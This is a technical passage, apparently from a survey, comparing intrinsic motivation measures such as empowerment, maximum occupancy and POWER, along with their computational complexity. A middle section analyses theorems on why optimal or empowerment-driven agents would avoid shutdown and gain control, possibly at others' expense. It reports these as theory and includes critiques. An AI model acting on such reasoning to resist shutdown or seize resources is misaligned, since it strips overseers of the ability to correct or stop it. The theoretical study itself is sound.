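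Belikov divides the entropy of the next state into two parts, H(S′) = H(S′|S) + I(S;S′). The first part cannot be predicted from the present state. The second is the simplest form of predictive information, which in general is the mutual information between past and future readings. Predictive information is zero at the screen, where past readings don't help predict future ones, and zero at the lamp, where the readings don't vary. At the dimmer it depends on how the agent acts. An agent that goes through the four levels in order has 2 bits of predictive information, but one that presses buttons at random has none. Empowerment, by contrast, reaches its full 2 bits with random presses.

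In 2013 Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed causal entropic forces, which push a physical system towards states from which it could follow many different paths. The force on a system in state x is

F(x) = T ∇S_τ(x),

where S_τ(x) is the entropy of the paths the system could take over the next period of length τ, ∇ gives the direction in which this entropy rises fastest, and T sets the strength of the force. A version for the three devices would use the entropy of future readings when the agent presses buttons at random. This grows by 2 bits per step at the screen and at the dimmer, and by nothing at the lamp. Empowerment differs because it subtracts the variety that the agent does not control.

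Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, count variety in actions as well as in states. Under their maximum occupancy principle, an agent maximises

V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) ) ],

where E is the average over possible futures, α is positive and β is zero or more. The first entropy measures how unpredictable the agent's own choices are. The second measures how unpredictable their results are. With α = 1 and β = 0, an agent that presses buttons at random gets 2 bits per step at every device, even at the lamp, where its presses do nothing. With β = 1 it gets 4 bits at the screen and still 2 at each of the others.

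The table shows the reward per step, in bits, when the agent stays at one device. "New" means the agent's first press, and "trained" means it has learned how the devices work.

| Drive | Screen | Dimmer | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, as a new agent estimates it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empowerment, as a trained agent estimates it | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Prediction error, new | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Prediction error, trained | 2 | 0 | 0 |
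| Information gain, new | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Information gain, trained | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learning progress, new | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Learning progress, trained | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State entropy, new or trained | 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 |
| Predictive information, new or trained | 0 | 0 to 2 | 0 |
| Path entropy with random presses | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Maximum occupancy, β = 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Maximum occupancy, β = 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

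Maximum occupancy leads to more purposeful behaviour when the agent can die. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated an agent in four rooms, each containing food. The agent used energy at every step and could do nothing once it ran out. With β = 0, it roamed all four rooms but headed straight for food when its energy was low, because dying would leave it with no further choices. An agent that maximised food stayed near one source most of the time. The researchers then made one room move the agent at random. Short-sighted agents with positive β spent more time there, but a discount factor closer to 1 reduced the attraction because the agent could not reliably reach food from inside the room.

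In the same four rooms, an agent that maximised five-step empowerment went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. The researchers concluded that maximum occupancy produces much more varied behaviour. However, the empowerment agent was greedy, whereas the occupancy agent planned far ahead, so the agents differed in more than their drives. Maximum occupancy also rewards random choices directly, so some of the extra variety is to be expected.

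In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) repeated the comparison with hidden information. They put two food sources in opposite corners of a five-by-five grid, and the agent had to stand on a source to tell whether it had food. Occupancy agents travelled between the two sources, while empowerment agents mostly stayed near one.

### Attempts to unify the drives

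Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also tested active inference, a theory in which agents choose actions they expect to minimise a quantity called free energy. The expected free energy of a plan can be written as risk plus ambiguity. Risk is the divergence between the outcomes the agent predicts and those it prefers. Ambiguity is how uncertain its observations would be even if it knew the state of the world. In the grid with hidden food, active-inference agents behaved much like empowerment agents and stayed near one source.

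Alex Kiefer argues in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* that we should expect this similarity, because empowerment, active inference and maximum occupancy all favour variety under some constraint. Empowerment requires that the agent be able to control the outcomes. Active inference also requires that the outcomes stay close to those the agent prefers. Kiefer cites an earlier claim that empowerment is the special case of active inference in which all plans are equally risky.

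Kiefer argues that simulations of maximum occupancy contain a hidden constraint, because they treat death as a state with no entropy, which agents therefore avoid. When a real body dies, it falls apart and the entropy of the whole system increases, so an agent that simply maximised entropy should seek death. The simulated agent avoids death only because the model separates it from its surroundings and counts its own actions. This objection is weaker when β = 0, the usual setting in the simulations, since only the entropy of actions then matters and a dead agent takes none. But it still shows that the agents' survival instinct depends on how the researchers describe death.

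Kiefer also notes that a negative β makes maximum occupancy approximate empowerment, because it then rewards varied actions with predictable results. With α = 1 and β = −1, the reward is 0 bits at the screen and 2 at the dimmer, as with empowerment. At the lamp, however, the reward is 2 bits while empowerment is 0, because the formula counts the variety of the agent's presses whether or not they have any effect.

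In *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) separated the way an agent updates its beliefs and selects actions from the quantity it tries to optimise. They found that empowerment, predictive information or a drive to seek knowledge could replace expected free energy while the rest of the method stayed largely the same. A biologist who accepted active inference as a description of how brains make inferences would therefore still have to find out which drive brains use. Kiefer's framework leaves the same question open, because the choice of constraint determines whether an agent prefers the screen or the dimmer.

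### Plasticity and empowerment

Abel and colleagues relate empowerment to an influence in the opposite direction. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, they define an agent's plasticity as the influence of its observations on its actions:

P = max I(O → A), taken over a set of possible environments.

Here O is the agent's observations during one period, A is its actions during another, and the arrow stands for directed information, extended to cover any two periods. In this framework, agents and environments are mathematically the same kind of object, since each responds to a history of signals with a new signal. An agent's plasticity therefore equals its environment's empowerment, so if two people play poker, each player's plasticity is the other's empowerment.

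They also prove that, over the same two periods, an agent's plasticity and empowerment add up to the mutual information between its actions and observations, given what happened earlier. This sum cannot exceed the number of bits that either the actions or the observations could carry. With four buttons and four readings, the limit is 2 bits per step. An agent that always presses the button matching the last picture on the screen reaches the limit through plasticity alone, while one that presses the dimmer's buttons at random reaches it through empowerment alone.

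Abel and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot maximise both plasticity and empowerment at once and that designers should balance them. This is true of the quantities they define, but "empowerment" in the theorem means the effective empowerment of one particular agent. Suppose an agent can see both the screen and the dimmer, and always sets the dimmer to match the last picture. It has 2 bits of plasticity per step, so its effective empowerment must be zero, even though its presses determine the dimmer's level. Anyone who had seen the picture could predict the level, so the press adds no information. The agent's potential empowerment is still at least 2 bits, because it could start choosing levels independently at any time. Being responsive therefore does not have to reduce an agent's ability to control things. The limit also applies only when both quantities cover the same periods, so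 an agent could learn first and later use what it had learned.

The definition of plasticity also implies that every agent in a deterministic environment has zero plasticity, even one that learns its way out of a maze, because the observations could not have been different. Abel and colleagues suggest instead measuring how observations affect an agent's memory or beliefs, which would avoid this problem for agents with limited memory. They leave practical methods of estimating plasticity to future work, so the theorem does not yet show how much the trade-off matters for real learning systems.

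## Whether empowerment tracks the value of keeping options open

Option value is what it is worth to be able to choose later, once it is known which outcome is wanted. For an agent that learns its task only after it has reached state s, the option value of s is the expected best outcome once the task is revealed:

V(s) = E_r[ max U(π, r | s) ], with the maximum taken over all policies π.

Here r is the task's reward function, U is the expected reward that policy π earns from s, and E_r is the average over the tasks that might come up. The agent sees the task before it picks its policy. If it had to pick the policy first, the maximum would be outside the average, and the value would be the same or lower.

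Salge and colleagues treat empowerment as a proxy for being prepared. Their "AI empowerment hypothesis" is that maximising empowerment makes an artificial agent behave in ways useful for a wide range of goals. They named one clear exception, which is that an agent that maximises empowerment will not go to a goal in a state with little empowerment, such as the end of a narrow tunnel. This exception leaves open whether highly empowered states are good places to wait for a task.

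### Two small examples

Ji and colleagues compare two starting states. In state X, the agent has two skills, and each takes it to a different target with certainty. In state Y, it has three skills and three targets. Each skill reaches its own target with probability 23/30 and each of the other two with probability 7/60. In both cases, the agent stays where it lands. The agent's empowerment, measured by where it lands, is 1 bit in state X. In state Y, it is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of variety minus 1.02 bits of noise, or about 0.57 bits.

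Suppose each target has a random reward, uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of the others. At X the agent takes the larger of two rewards, which averages 2/3. At Y it aims for the largest of three, which averages 3/4, but it sometimes misses. Each skill reaches its own target with probability 46/60 and each of the other two with probability 7/60. The other two rewards sum to 3/4 on average, so the option value at Y is 46/60 × 3/4 + 7/60 × 3/4 = 0.6625.

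An agent that had to pick a skill before seeing the rewards would average 0.5 at either state. Choosing afterward therefore adds 0.167 at X and 0.1625 at Y. Empowerment is 43% lower at Y than at X, but the gain from choosing later is less than 3% lower. If the skills at Y were slightly more reliable, hitting their own targets with probability 0.8, Y would be the better place to wait, even though its empowerment would still be a third lower than X's.

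| Starting state | Empowerment | Option value, uniform rewards |
|---|---|---|
| X: two targets, no misses | 1 bit | 0.667 |
| Y: three targets, hit with probability 23/30 | 0.57 bits | 0.6625 |
| Y: three targets, hit with probability 0.8 | 0.66 bits | 0.675 |

The two measures give conflicting results because a miss destroys much of the information that the outcome carries about the agent's choice but has a smaller effect on reward. The agent still collects the value of the other target, which averages 0.375 when it was aiming for the best of the three.

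### Empowerment as a radius

Ji and colleagues explain the disagreement geometrically. They describe each behaviour by its occupancy distribution, the probability of finding the agent in each state at a random future moment. With three states, each distribution is a point in a triangle. The agent is certain to be in one particular state at a corner and equally likely to be in any of the three at the centre.

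From a given starting state, an agent can usually produce only some of these points. If it can produce two of them, it can also produce every point on the line between them by choosing randomly between the two behaviours. In a finite world, the reachable points therefore form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. For X, the polytope is a line segment between the two targets. For Y, it is a small triangle inside the large one, because no skill reaches its target with certainty.

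Ji and colleagues prove that potential empowerment, the influence the agent could have, is the radius of this polytope:

E_pot(s) = min max D_KL(p ‖ q).

Here p is any reachable point, q is any possible centre, and the distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Empowerment is the distance between the best centre and its farthest reachable point, where the best centre is the one that makes this distance smallest. At X, the best centre gives each target a probability of 1/2, and both ends of the segment are 1 bit away. At Y, it gives each target a probability of 1/3, and all three corners are 0.57 bits away.

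The proof uses a standard result of information theory, that a channel's capacity equals the radius of its set of output distributions. It also shows that the best skills are all at corners of the polytope, because a mixture of two behaviours is always closer to the centre than the farther of the two and so cannot lie at the full radius. The average of these skills is the centre.

This makes precise an older idea that empowered states are "central", but the centre is a distribution over future states rather than a place. Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference with a room where parts of the floor are open only to an agent that holds a key. An agent that maximised potential empowerment first fetched the key and then walked to the middle of the room, where more futures are reachable with the key than without it.

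Empowerment can also be interpreted in terms of time. Suppose an agent in the middle of the open grid wants to get to a particular one of the 13 cells it can reach within two steps, and restarts from the same place after each failure. It needs 13 attempts on average if it picks at random among 13 skills, one for each cell, but only one if it uses the right skill. The base-2 logarithms of these numbers differ by log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits, which is the agent's two-step empowerment. Ji and colleagues prove that, in general, empowerment is the largest average reduction in the logarithm of the expected number of attempts that an agent can get by committing to a skill.

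They connect this result to bottlenecks, such as a doorway between two rooms, where choosing "left" or "right" strongly affects where the agent soon arrives. On eight-by-eight grids divided by a wall, empowerment was highest at the opening when the discount factor was 0.95. It was highest in the middle of each half when the discount factor was 0.5 and the opening was in a corner. The equation holds in every state, so it is not specific to doorways. The evidence about doorways comes from these small grids and depends on the timescale.

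### A guaranteed minimum in finite worlds

The geometry allows a partial proof of Salge and colleagues' hypothesis. Ji and colleagues assume a finite number of states and draw the reward of each state independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. Such rewards are isotropic, meaning that no state or combination of states matters more than another. An agent with a fixed set of skills sees the rewards and picks the skill with the highest expected reward. On average it earns J, and

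J ≥ I / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8,

where I is the effective empowerment of its skills. This comes to at least 0.34 units of reward per bit. Because the inequality holds for any set of skills, it also holds for the set that reaches potential empowerment.

The proof has two steps. First, the agent can always do at least as well as the better of two alternatives, one particular skill and the average of all its skills. If rewards have mean zero, the expected value of having this choice is proportional to the distance between the two occupancy distributions. Second, mutual information can be large only if skills are, on average, far from their common average. High mutual information therefore implies that the choice is valuable.

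The guarantee is only a lower bound, and the actual value can exceed it by very different amounts in different states. The bound is 0.34 at X and 0.20 at Y, while the actual values under Ji and colleagues' assumptions are about 0.80 and 0.95. In their simulations, the bound became tighter as actions became more reliable and looser as the number of targets grew.

Their ranking of Y above X depends on how they scale the rewards. They give each target a variance equal to the number of targets, which is 2 at X and 3 at Y, so that dividing one state into two smaller ones does not change any values. But X and Y have different targets, not the same targets described in more or less detail, and the scaling favours Y by making its rewards vary more. With a variance of 1 at both, X stays slightly ahead, at 0.56 to 0.55. With a hit probability of 0.8, however, Y is ahead even with equal variances, at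 0.59. Empowerment can therefore still rank two states in the wrong order under the conditions of the theorem, a finite world with isotropic rewards.

### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee disappears when states are continuous and rewards vary smoothly. Ji and colleagues consider an agent that can go directly to any of K targets and stay there. If its state is observed at a random future time, its empowerment is γ log₂ K bits, because with probability 1 − γ the observation comes before the agent has moved. They then place all K targets inside a ball of radius ε. If the reward changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, the expected rewards of any two skills differ by at most 2γε.

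For example, suppose 1,024 targets lie within a millimetre of a point on a table, and the reward changes by at most 1 per metre. With γ = 0.9, the agent has 0.9 × 10 = 9 bits of empowerment. Adding more targets within the same millimetre raises empowerment without limit, but the expected rewards of any two skills never differ by more than 0.0018. An agent that could choose only between two opposite ends of the table would have far less empowerment, even though it could gain far more from its choice.

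The proof works because mutual information depends only on whether outcomes can be told apart, not on how far apart they are. This causes no problem in the finite theorem, because the rewards of neighbouring states are unrelated and one of 1,024 adjacent targets may well be much better than the rest. Sensor noise keeps empowerment finite in continuous systems, but it would solve the problem only if it were about as large as the differences that matter for the task.

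The second failure occurs even in finite worlds, when rewards are anisotropic (they vary more in some directions than in others). The guaranteed minimum then shrinks in proportion to the smallest standard deviation in any direction, and it can fall to zero. Ji and colleagues show this by taking the same K targets and putting all the variation in rewards into a direction in which the skills do not differ. This happens, for instance, if the rewards of all the targets always rise and fall together. Every skill then earns the same reward, so seeing the rewards before choosing has no value, but empowerment is still γ log₂ K bits.

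These constructed cases do not show how often empowerment misleads an agent in practice. But most tasks people care about have rewards that are smooth (a cup a millimetre to the left is usually as good) or anisotropic (most details of a room are irrelevant to making tea). A designer who uses empowerment to prepare an agent for such tasks has to choose sensors that register the differences that affect the reward.

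### POWER and what optimal policies tend to do

A different approach is to measure option value directly. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define a quantity they write as POWER:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_R[ V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ].

V*_R(s, γ) is the largest expected sum of discounted rewards that any policy can earn from s under reward function R. Subtracting R(s) removes the current state's reward, which the agent receives whatever it does, and the factor in front turns the sum into a per-step average. With independent uniform rewards, POWER is 0.667 at X and 0.6625 at Y, the same as the option values above.

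Turner and colleagues wanted to test the instrumental convergence thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in 2012. It holds that some intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, help with so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Suppose an agent can either let someone shut it down or avoid shutdown and end up at one of two targets. Any three different rewards, such as 5, 3 and 1, can be assigned to these three end states in six ways, and being off gets the highest reward in only two of them. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward therefore avoids shutdown in the other four.

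The theorem generalises this count. It applies when the long-run options after one action contain a copy of those after another, so that swapping the labels of some states turns each option in the smaller set into one in the larger. The proof pairs every reward function that favours the smaller set with a relabelled version that favours the larger. No two are paired with the same version, so among all the relabelled versions of a reward function, at least as many favour the larger set as favour the smaller. The theorem uses "most reward functions" in this sense, which allows ties.

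The original result guarantees only that at least half of the relabelled rewards favour keeping options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthens this guarantee when there is more symmetry. In a small example where the agent can end up shut down or in any of three other states, at least three-quarters of the relabelled rewards favour avoiding shutdown. The paper suggests that perhaps one reward function in a million would make dying immediately optimal in the video game Pac-Man.

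The theorem covers only optimal policies in finite, fully observable worlds, and Turner and colleagues note that learned policies are rarely optimal and most real tasks are only partly observable. Irregular randomness can also destroy the symmetry that the proof needs. The result about shutdown concerns long-run average reward. A version for other discount factors requires stricter symmetries and a choice that the agent cannot postpone, so it hardly applies to an agent walking around a room. POWER also differs little between places in the room. If an agent can step back and forth between two states, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ.

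Seeking POWER can also be suboptimal for most reward functions. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions. POWER even counts policies that an agent would never find. By this measure, anyone who buys a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some policy picks the right numbers. Turner and colleagues therefore propose a variant based on the policies that an agent knows. The distinction resembles the one between potential and effective empowerment.

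The vote also gives every relabelled reward function equal weight, but designers do not choose rewards by shuffling them among states, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some versions are more likely than others. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading theorems of this kind face five challenges. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, contends that the argument for an existential risk from power-seeking AI needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that none of the thesis's leading defences establishes such a version. Turner and colleagues themselves wrote that their theorem does not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

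### How POWER differs from empowerment

POWER depends on a distribution of rewards, while empowerment depends on a sensor and needs no rewards. They also grow at different rates as options are added. An agent that can go to any of K states and stay there has log₂ K bits of one-step empowerment and, with uniform rewards, a POWER of K/(K + 1). Going from one option to two adds 1 bit and raises POWER from 0.5 to 0.667. Going from 512 to 1,024 also adds 1 bit, but raises POWER only from 0.998 to 0.999. Both measures rank such states in the same order, but they would lead to different behavior in an agent that had to give up something else to gain options. An agent seeking empowerment would give up as much for the tenth doubling of its options as for the first.

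Turner and colleagues prefer POWER partly because empowerment with a fixed horizon can miss some kinds of control. For example, a traveller might visit one of two towns on the first day and one of two others on the second. On one map the first town determines the second, and on another the traveller can combine them freely. If empowerment counts only where the traveller is at the end of one day, it is 1 bit on both maps, whichever day is used. With uniformly distributed rewards and both days counting equally, the best trip is worth 1.23 on average on the first map and 1.33 on the second. Turner and colleagues concede that empowerment could be adjusted to count whole trajectories. It would then be 1 bit on the first map and 2 bits on the second.

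They also object that empowerment can keep alternating between two values as the horizon grows. Ji and colleagues avoid this by using a random horizon. Neither change makes empowerment equal to option value, because empowerment would still rank X and Y in the wrong order when the skills at Y hit their targets with probability 0.8.

### Power-seeking in an agent that is given this drive

The agents in Turner and colleagues' theorem seek control only if it helps them achieve some other goal. An agent rewarded only for its own empowerment has control as its goal, so we can conclude that it seeks control without considering what most reward functions favor. Given a choice between being off (0 bits) and going to X (1 bit), it goes to X. POWER, by contrast, assigns being off a value of 0.5 when rewards are uniformly distributed, because being off is the best outcome for some tasks. Thorstad criticizes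 the inference from arbitrary goals to power-seeking, so that criticism does not apply to an empowerment-maximizing agent either.

How strongly such an agent would resist shutdown depends on its sensor and horizon. A greedy agent with a horizon of ten steps has no reason to prevent a shutdown a hundred steps away, although one that maximises the discounted sum of its future empowerment might. Neither agent gains empowerment from resources whose effects it cannot sense. An assigned task with a large enough reward could also outweigh the drive for empowerment.

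It is less clear whether such an agent would take control away from others. Turner and colleagues say that they do not yet formally understand when policies that seek POWER disempower other agents, and the definition of empowerment does not settle the question. An agent can gain options without reducing anyone else's by learning to open a door, but if it takes the only key, it gains them at the expense of everyone else who needs the door.

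## Why exact empowerment is hard to compute

An agent that seeks empowerment has to calculate how much of it each state offers. Symmetry was enough to do this for the unreliable switch, and counting cells was enough for the open grid. Most channels have no such shortcut, so the agent has to search for the best probability distribution over its actions. The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which dates from 1972 and finds the capacity of any channel with finitely many inputs and outputs. It works well on small channels, but the channels that define empowerment quickly become enormous.

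### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

The algorithm needs a table of the probabilities p(y|a) of each outcome y after each action a. It starts with all actions equally likely and then repeats three steps:

1. Pool the outcomes of all actions, weighted by the current action probabilities: q(y) = Σ p(a) p(y|a).
2. For each action, calculate how far its outcomes lie from the pool: d(a) = Σ p(y|a) log₂[p(y|a)/q(y)].
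3. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power d(a), and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

The average of d(a) over the actions is the current mutual information. The algorithm makes actions with distinctive outcomes more probable and those whose outcomes resemble the pooled outcomes less probable. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) stop the algorithm when the mutual information changes by less than a chosen amount.

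Suppose action 0 always gives outcome 0, while action 1 gives outcome 0 or outcome 1 with equal probability. If the agent picks both actions equally often, it sees outcome 0 three-quarters of the time. The distances from the pool are then d(0) = log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits and d(1) = ½ log₂(0.5/0.75) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.25) ≈ 0.208 bits, which average 0.311 bits. Step 3 multiplies the probability of action 0 by 1.333 and that of action 1 by 1.155. After rescaling, the probability of action 1 falls from 0.5 to about 0.46.

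| Updates | Probability of action 1 | d(0), bits | d(1), bits | Mutual information, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.426 | 0.345 | 0.289 | 0.321 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

At the limit both actions are equally far from the pool, so step 3 no longer changes anything. The pool is then the centre in Ji and colleagues' geometric account, and the capacity of 0.322 bits is the radius. Because the radius is the smallest possible value of the largest distance, the larger of d(0) and d(1) is never below the capacity. The values after three updates therefore place the capacity between 0.321 and 0.345 bits. This range is a safer guide to when to stop than the size of the last change.

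Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, who used the algorithm for their empowerment agents, note that the problem is concave, so the mutual information has no separate lower peaks where the search could get stuck.

Treating all actions as equally likely avoids the search, but it can give badly wrong values. Jung and colleagues describe an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. The agent can choose between two outcomes, so its empowerment is 1 bit, but with equal probabilities the mutual information is only 0.08 bits. The error can grow with the horizon. In another of their examples, most of the 32 five-step action sequences take the agent into a state it cannot leave, and equal probabilities give 0.19 bits instead of the correct 1 bit.

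### Action sequences multiply

Each update of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm takes time roughly proportional to the size of the table, so information theorists usually call the algorithm efficient. But n-step empowerment treats every sequence of n actions as a separate input, so with |A| actions to choose from at each step, the table has |A|ⁿ rows. This is why Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, say that the algorithm has exponential complexity.

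Crafter, a two-dimensional survival and building game similar to Minecraft, has 17 actions, which form 17¹⁰ ≈ 2 × 10¹² sequences over ten steps. Storing one eight-byte probability for each sequence would take 16 terabytes, before recording any outcomes, and an eleventh step would multiply this by 17. Jung and colleagues' version for continuous states evaluates sampled outcomes of every sequence under every other sequence, so the work per update grows with the square of the number of sequences. Ten steps in Crafter would take about 4 × 10²⁴ evaluations per update, even with a single sample for each sequence. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) mentions an earlier calculation with 12 actions and 15 steps, in which researchers evaluated a random subset of the 1.5 × 10¹⁶ sequences.

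### When counting is enough

In a deterministic world, the algorithm needs only one update. On the open grid, five of the 25 two-step sequences end at the starting cell, so that cell has a total probability of 1/5, and the update multiplies each of those sequences' probabilities by 5. If only one sequence reaches a cell, the update multiplies that sequence's probability by 25. After rescaling, each of the 13 cells has a probability of 1/13, and the mutual information is log₂ 13.

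An agent that knows this can skip the algorithm and count the distinct final readings. A program can do this by keeping a list of the states reachable so far, applying every action to each of them, and deleting duplicates before the next step. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* states that, with five actions, one must still evaluate all 5ⁿ sequences, but that is true only of a program that follows each sequence separately. For ten steps on the open grid, the list method finds all 221 reachable cells in 3,350 moves, compared with 9,765,625 sequences to follow separately. Its running time is polynomial in the number of states, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of that number.

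This shortcut fails when there is noise, because two sequences may lead to the same cells with different probabilities, and merging them would lose information that the algorithm needs. A program could still merge sequences that produce identical probabilities, but on a slippery floor there may be few of these.

### States multiply too

A running time that is polynomial in the number of states helps only if there are few states. A room with 100 lamps, each on or off, has 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰ states, even though a description of the room fits on a page. In the version of Crafter that *Scaling Empowered Agents* uses, each observation consists of 1,345 numbers. If each number could take only two values, there would be about 10⁴⁰⁵ possible observations. Most could never occur in the game, but finding out which ones can is part of the problem. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process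 problems* points out that, when a world has such a compact description, it is provably impossible to compute an optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the description.

The agent also has to repeat the calculation for different starting states. Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid. The taxi's position, the passenger's location and the destination combine into 500 states. The taxi has six actions, which make 216 three-step sequences, so the calculation covers 108,000 pairs of a state and a sequence. At ten steps there would be about 30 billion. A greedy agent needs the empowerment only of the states it could move to next, but an agent that looks further ahead needs it for every state it might pass through. *Scaling Empowered Agents* describes this as two nested problems, finding the empowerment of each state and finding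 a policy that reaches the best states.

Hidden information adds more starting points to the calculation. In Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's grid with hidden food, what an agent could achieve depended on both its position and its beliefs about the food, so they enumerated every sequence of actions separately for each combination of the two.

### Why a clever algorithm will probably not help

The size of the table shows only that one method is slow, but complexity theory can show that every method is likely to be slow. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, studied how hard it is to find a policy that earns the most reward. A computer can find the best policy in polynomial time if the agent observes the full state at every step, but the problem is NP-complete if the agent observes nothing. NP-complete problems are the hardest problems whose proposed solutions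 are easy to check. No one knows a polynomial-time method for any of them, and a polynomial-time method for one would lead to polynomial-time methods for all the others.

The result is about reward, but a short argument extends it to empowerment. The argument uses a machine with 100 two-way switches and 400 rules. Each rule lists positions for three switches, such as "switch 4 up, switch 19 down, switch 73 up", and is satisfied if at least one of those switches is in its listed position. The machine secretly picks one rule at random while the agent sets the switches one by one. At the end, a lamp lights if the switches satisfy that rule. Instead of setting the first switch, the agent can press an "off" button that keeps the lamp dark. The agent's sensor shows only the lamp.

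If some setting satisfies all 400 rules, an agent with a fixed plan can reliably light the lamp or keep it dark, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. If no setting does, every plan to light the lamp fails at least one time in 400, and the agent has at most 0.987 bits. Calculating the agent's empowerment accurately would therefore show whether all 400 rules can hold at once. Deciding this for any number of switches and rules is an NP-complete problem. Yet the machine has only about 80,000 states, because its state only records which rule it picked, which switch comes next and whether the agent has already satisfied the rule. So the open-loop empowerment of a noisy world is hard to calculate even when there are few states, unless every NP-complete problem turns out to be easy.

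The "off" button makes the argument more general, because empowerment over the lamp then depends only on the best chance any plan has of lighting it, and rises with that chance. Empowerment is 0.322 bits if the chance is one-half, as in the two-action example above, and 1 bit if success is certain. Calculating empowerment is therefore at least as hard as finding the best chance of reaching a goal.

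This also covers agents that react to partial observations. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning with partial observations is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem and probably harder. They also showed that such an agent most likely could not carry out the best policy efficiently, even after unlimited time to prepare. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that polynomial-time methods are unlikely to guarantee even a nearly optimal policy. This last result is about policies that earn reward, so it applies to approximations of empowerment only by analogy.

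### What feedback and full observation change

An agent that can react to observations has more possible plans. With 17 actions, there are 289 fixed plans of two steps. If the agent sees one of ten readings between the steps, a plan must specify the first action and a response to each reading, so there are 17¹¹ ≈ 3.4 × 10¹³ plans. But feedback can also make the calculation much easier. Suppose the machine with the switches showed which rule it had picked before the agent set any switches. The agent could then satisfy that rule with a single switch. Its empowerment would always be 1 bit, and calculating it would not require finding out whether all the rules can hold at once.

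An agent that sees the full state can plan backwards from the last step. It finds the best action for every state at that step, then at the step before, and so on, without listing complete plans. If only two final outcomes matter, such as whether a lamp is on or off, this is enough to find closed-loop empowerment. The agent plans once to maximize the probability that the lamp ends up on and once to minimize it, then applies the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to these two policies. Every other policy gives a probability between these two extremes, so including it cannot increase the capacity.

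This method does not extend easily to sensors with many readings. A fairly short list of linear equations defines Ji and colleagues' polytope of reachable futures, but the best skills are at its corners, and there can be a huge number of corners. With 5 actions and 13 states, there are 5¹³ ≈ 1.2 billion ways of assigning one action to each state. Searching for good policies can also get stuck, unlike searching for good action probabilities. If two skills begin as identical copies, the outcome cannot be used to tell which one the agent used, so a method that improves each skill by how recognisable its outcomes are has no basis for changing either. The theorems about planning do not settle whether a fast exact method exists for closed-loop empowerment in fully observed worlds with many outcomes.

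### Channels with memory

*Memory effects can make the transmission capability of a communication channel uncomputable* (Elkouss and Pérez-García, 2016) proves a more extreme result for channels whose behaviour depends on an internal state changed by earlier inputs. No algorithm can calculate the capacity of every such channel to within 0.2 bits per use, even if the channels have only ten possible inputs, two possible outputs and 62 internal states. This does not necessarily rule out computing empowerment.

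The proof splits each input into two parts. One part steers a machine that responds partly at random, and the other carries the message. The message gets through if the machine is in one of a set of favourable states, and otherwise the output is pure noise. Special inputs let the sender freeze the machine in a favourable state or reset it. The capacity then equals the highest probability of steering the machine into a favourable state with a sequence of any length. Mathematicians had already proved that no algorithm can find this probability for every machine. Trying ever longer sequences doesn't solve the problem, because there is no general way to determine when to stop.

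An agent's world also has memory, because each action changes the state in which the next one takes effect. Klyubin and colleagues described the world this way in 2005. Elkouss and Pérez-García's theorem concerns the rate at which information gets through a channel that runs forever, whereas empowerment with a fixed horizon treats a whole sequence of actions as a single use of a channel that always starts from the same state. There are finitely many sequences, so in a finite world with known probabilities the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can reach any desired accuracy, given enough time. A discount factor has a similar effect, because it gives little weight to events in the distant future.

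The uncomputability result therefore does not apply to the usual definitions of empowerment, but it would be relevant to a measure of how much information an agent could transmit per step over an unlimited lifetime in a world whose state it cannot see.

In continuous worlds, exact empowerment is hard to compute because there is no general formula for it. Salge and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the capacity of a general continuous channel had no known analytic solution, even when noise keeps that capacity finite. Researchers have to sample the outcomes or assume that the channel has a simple form.

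### Learning the probabilities from experience

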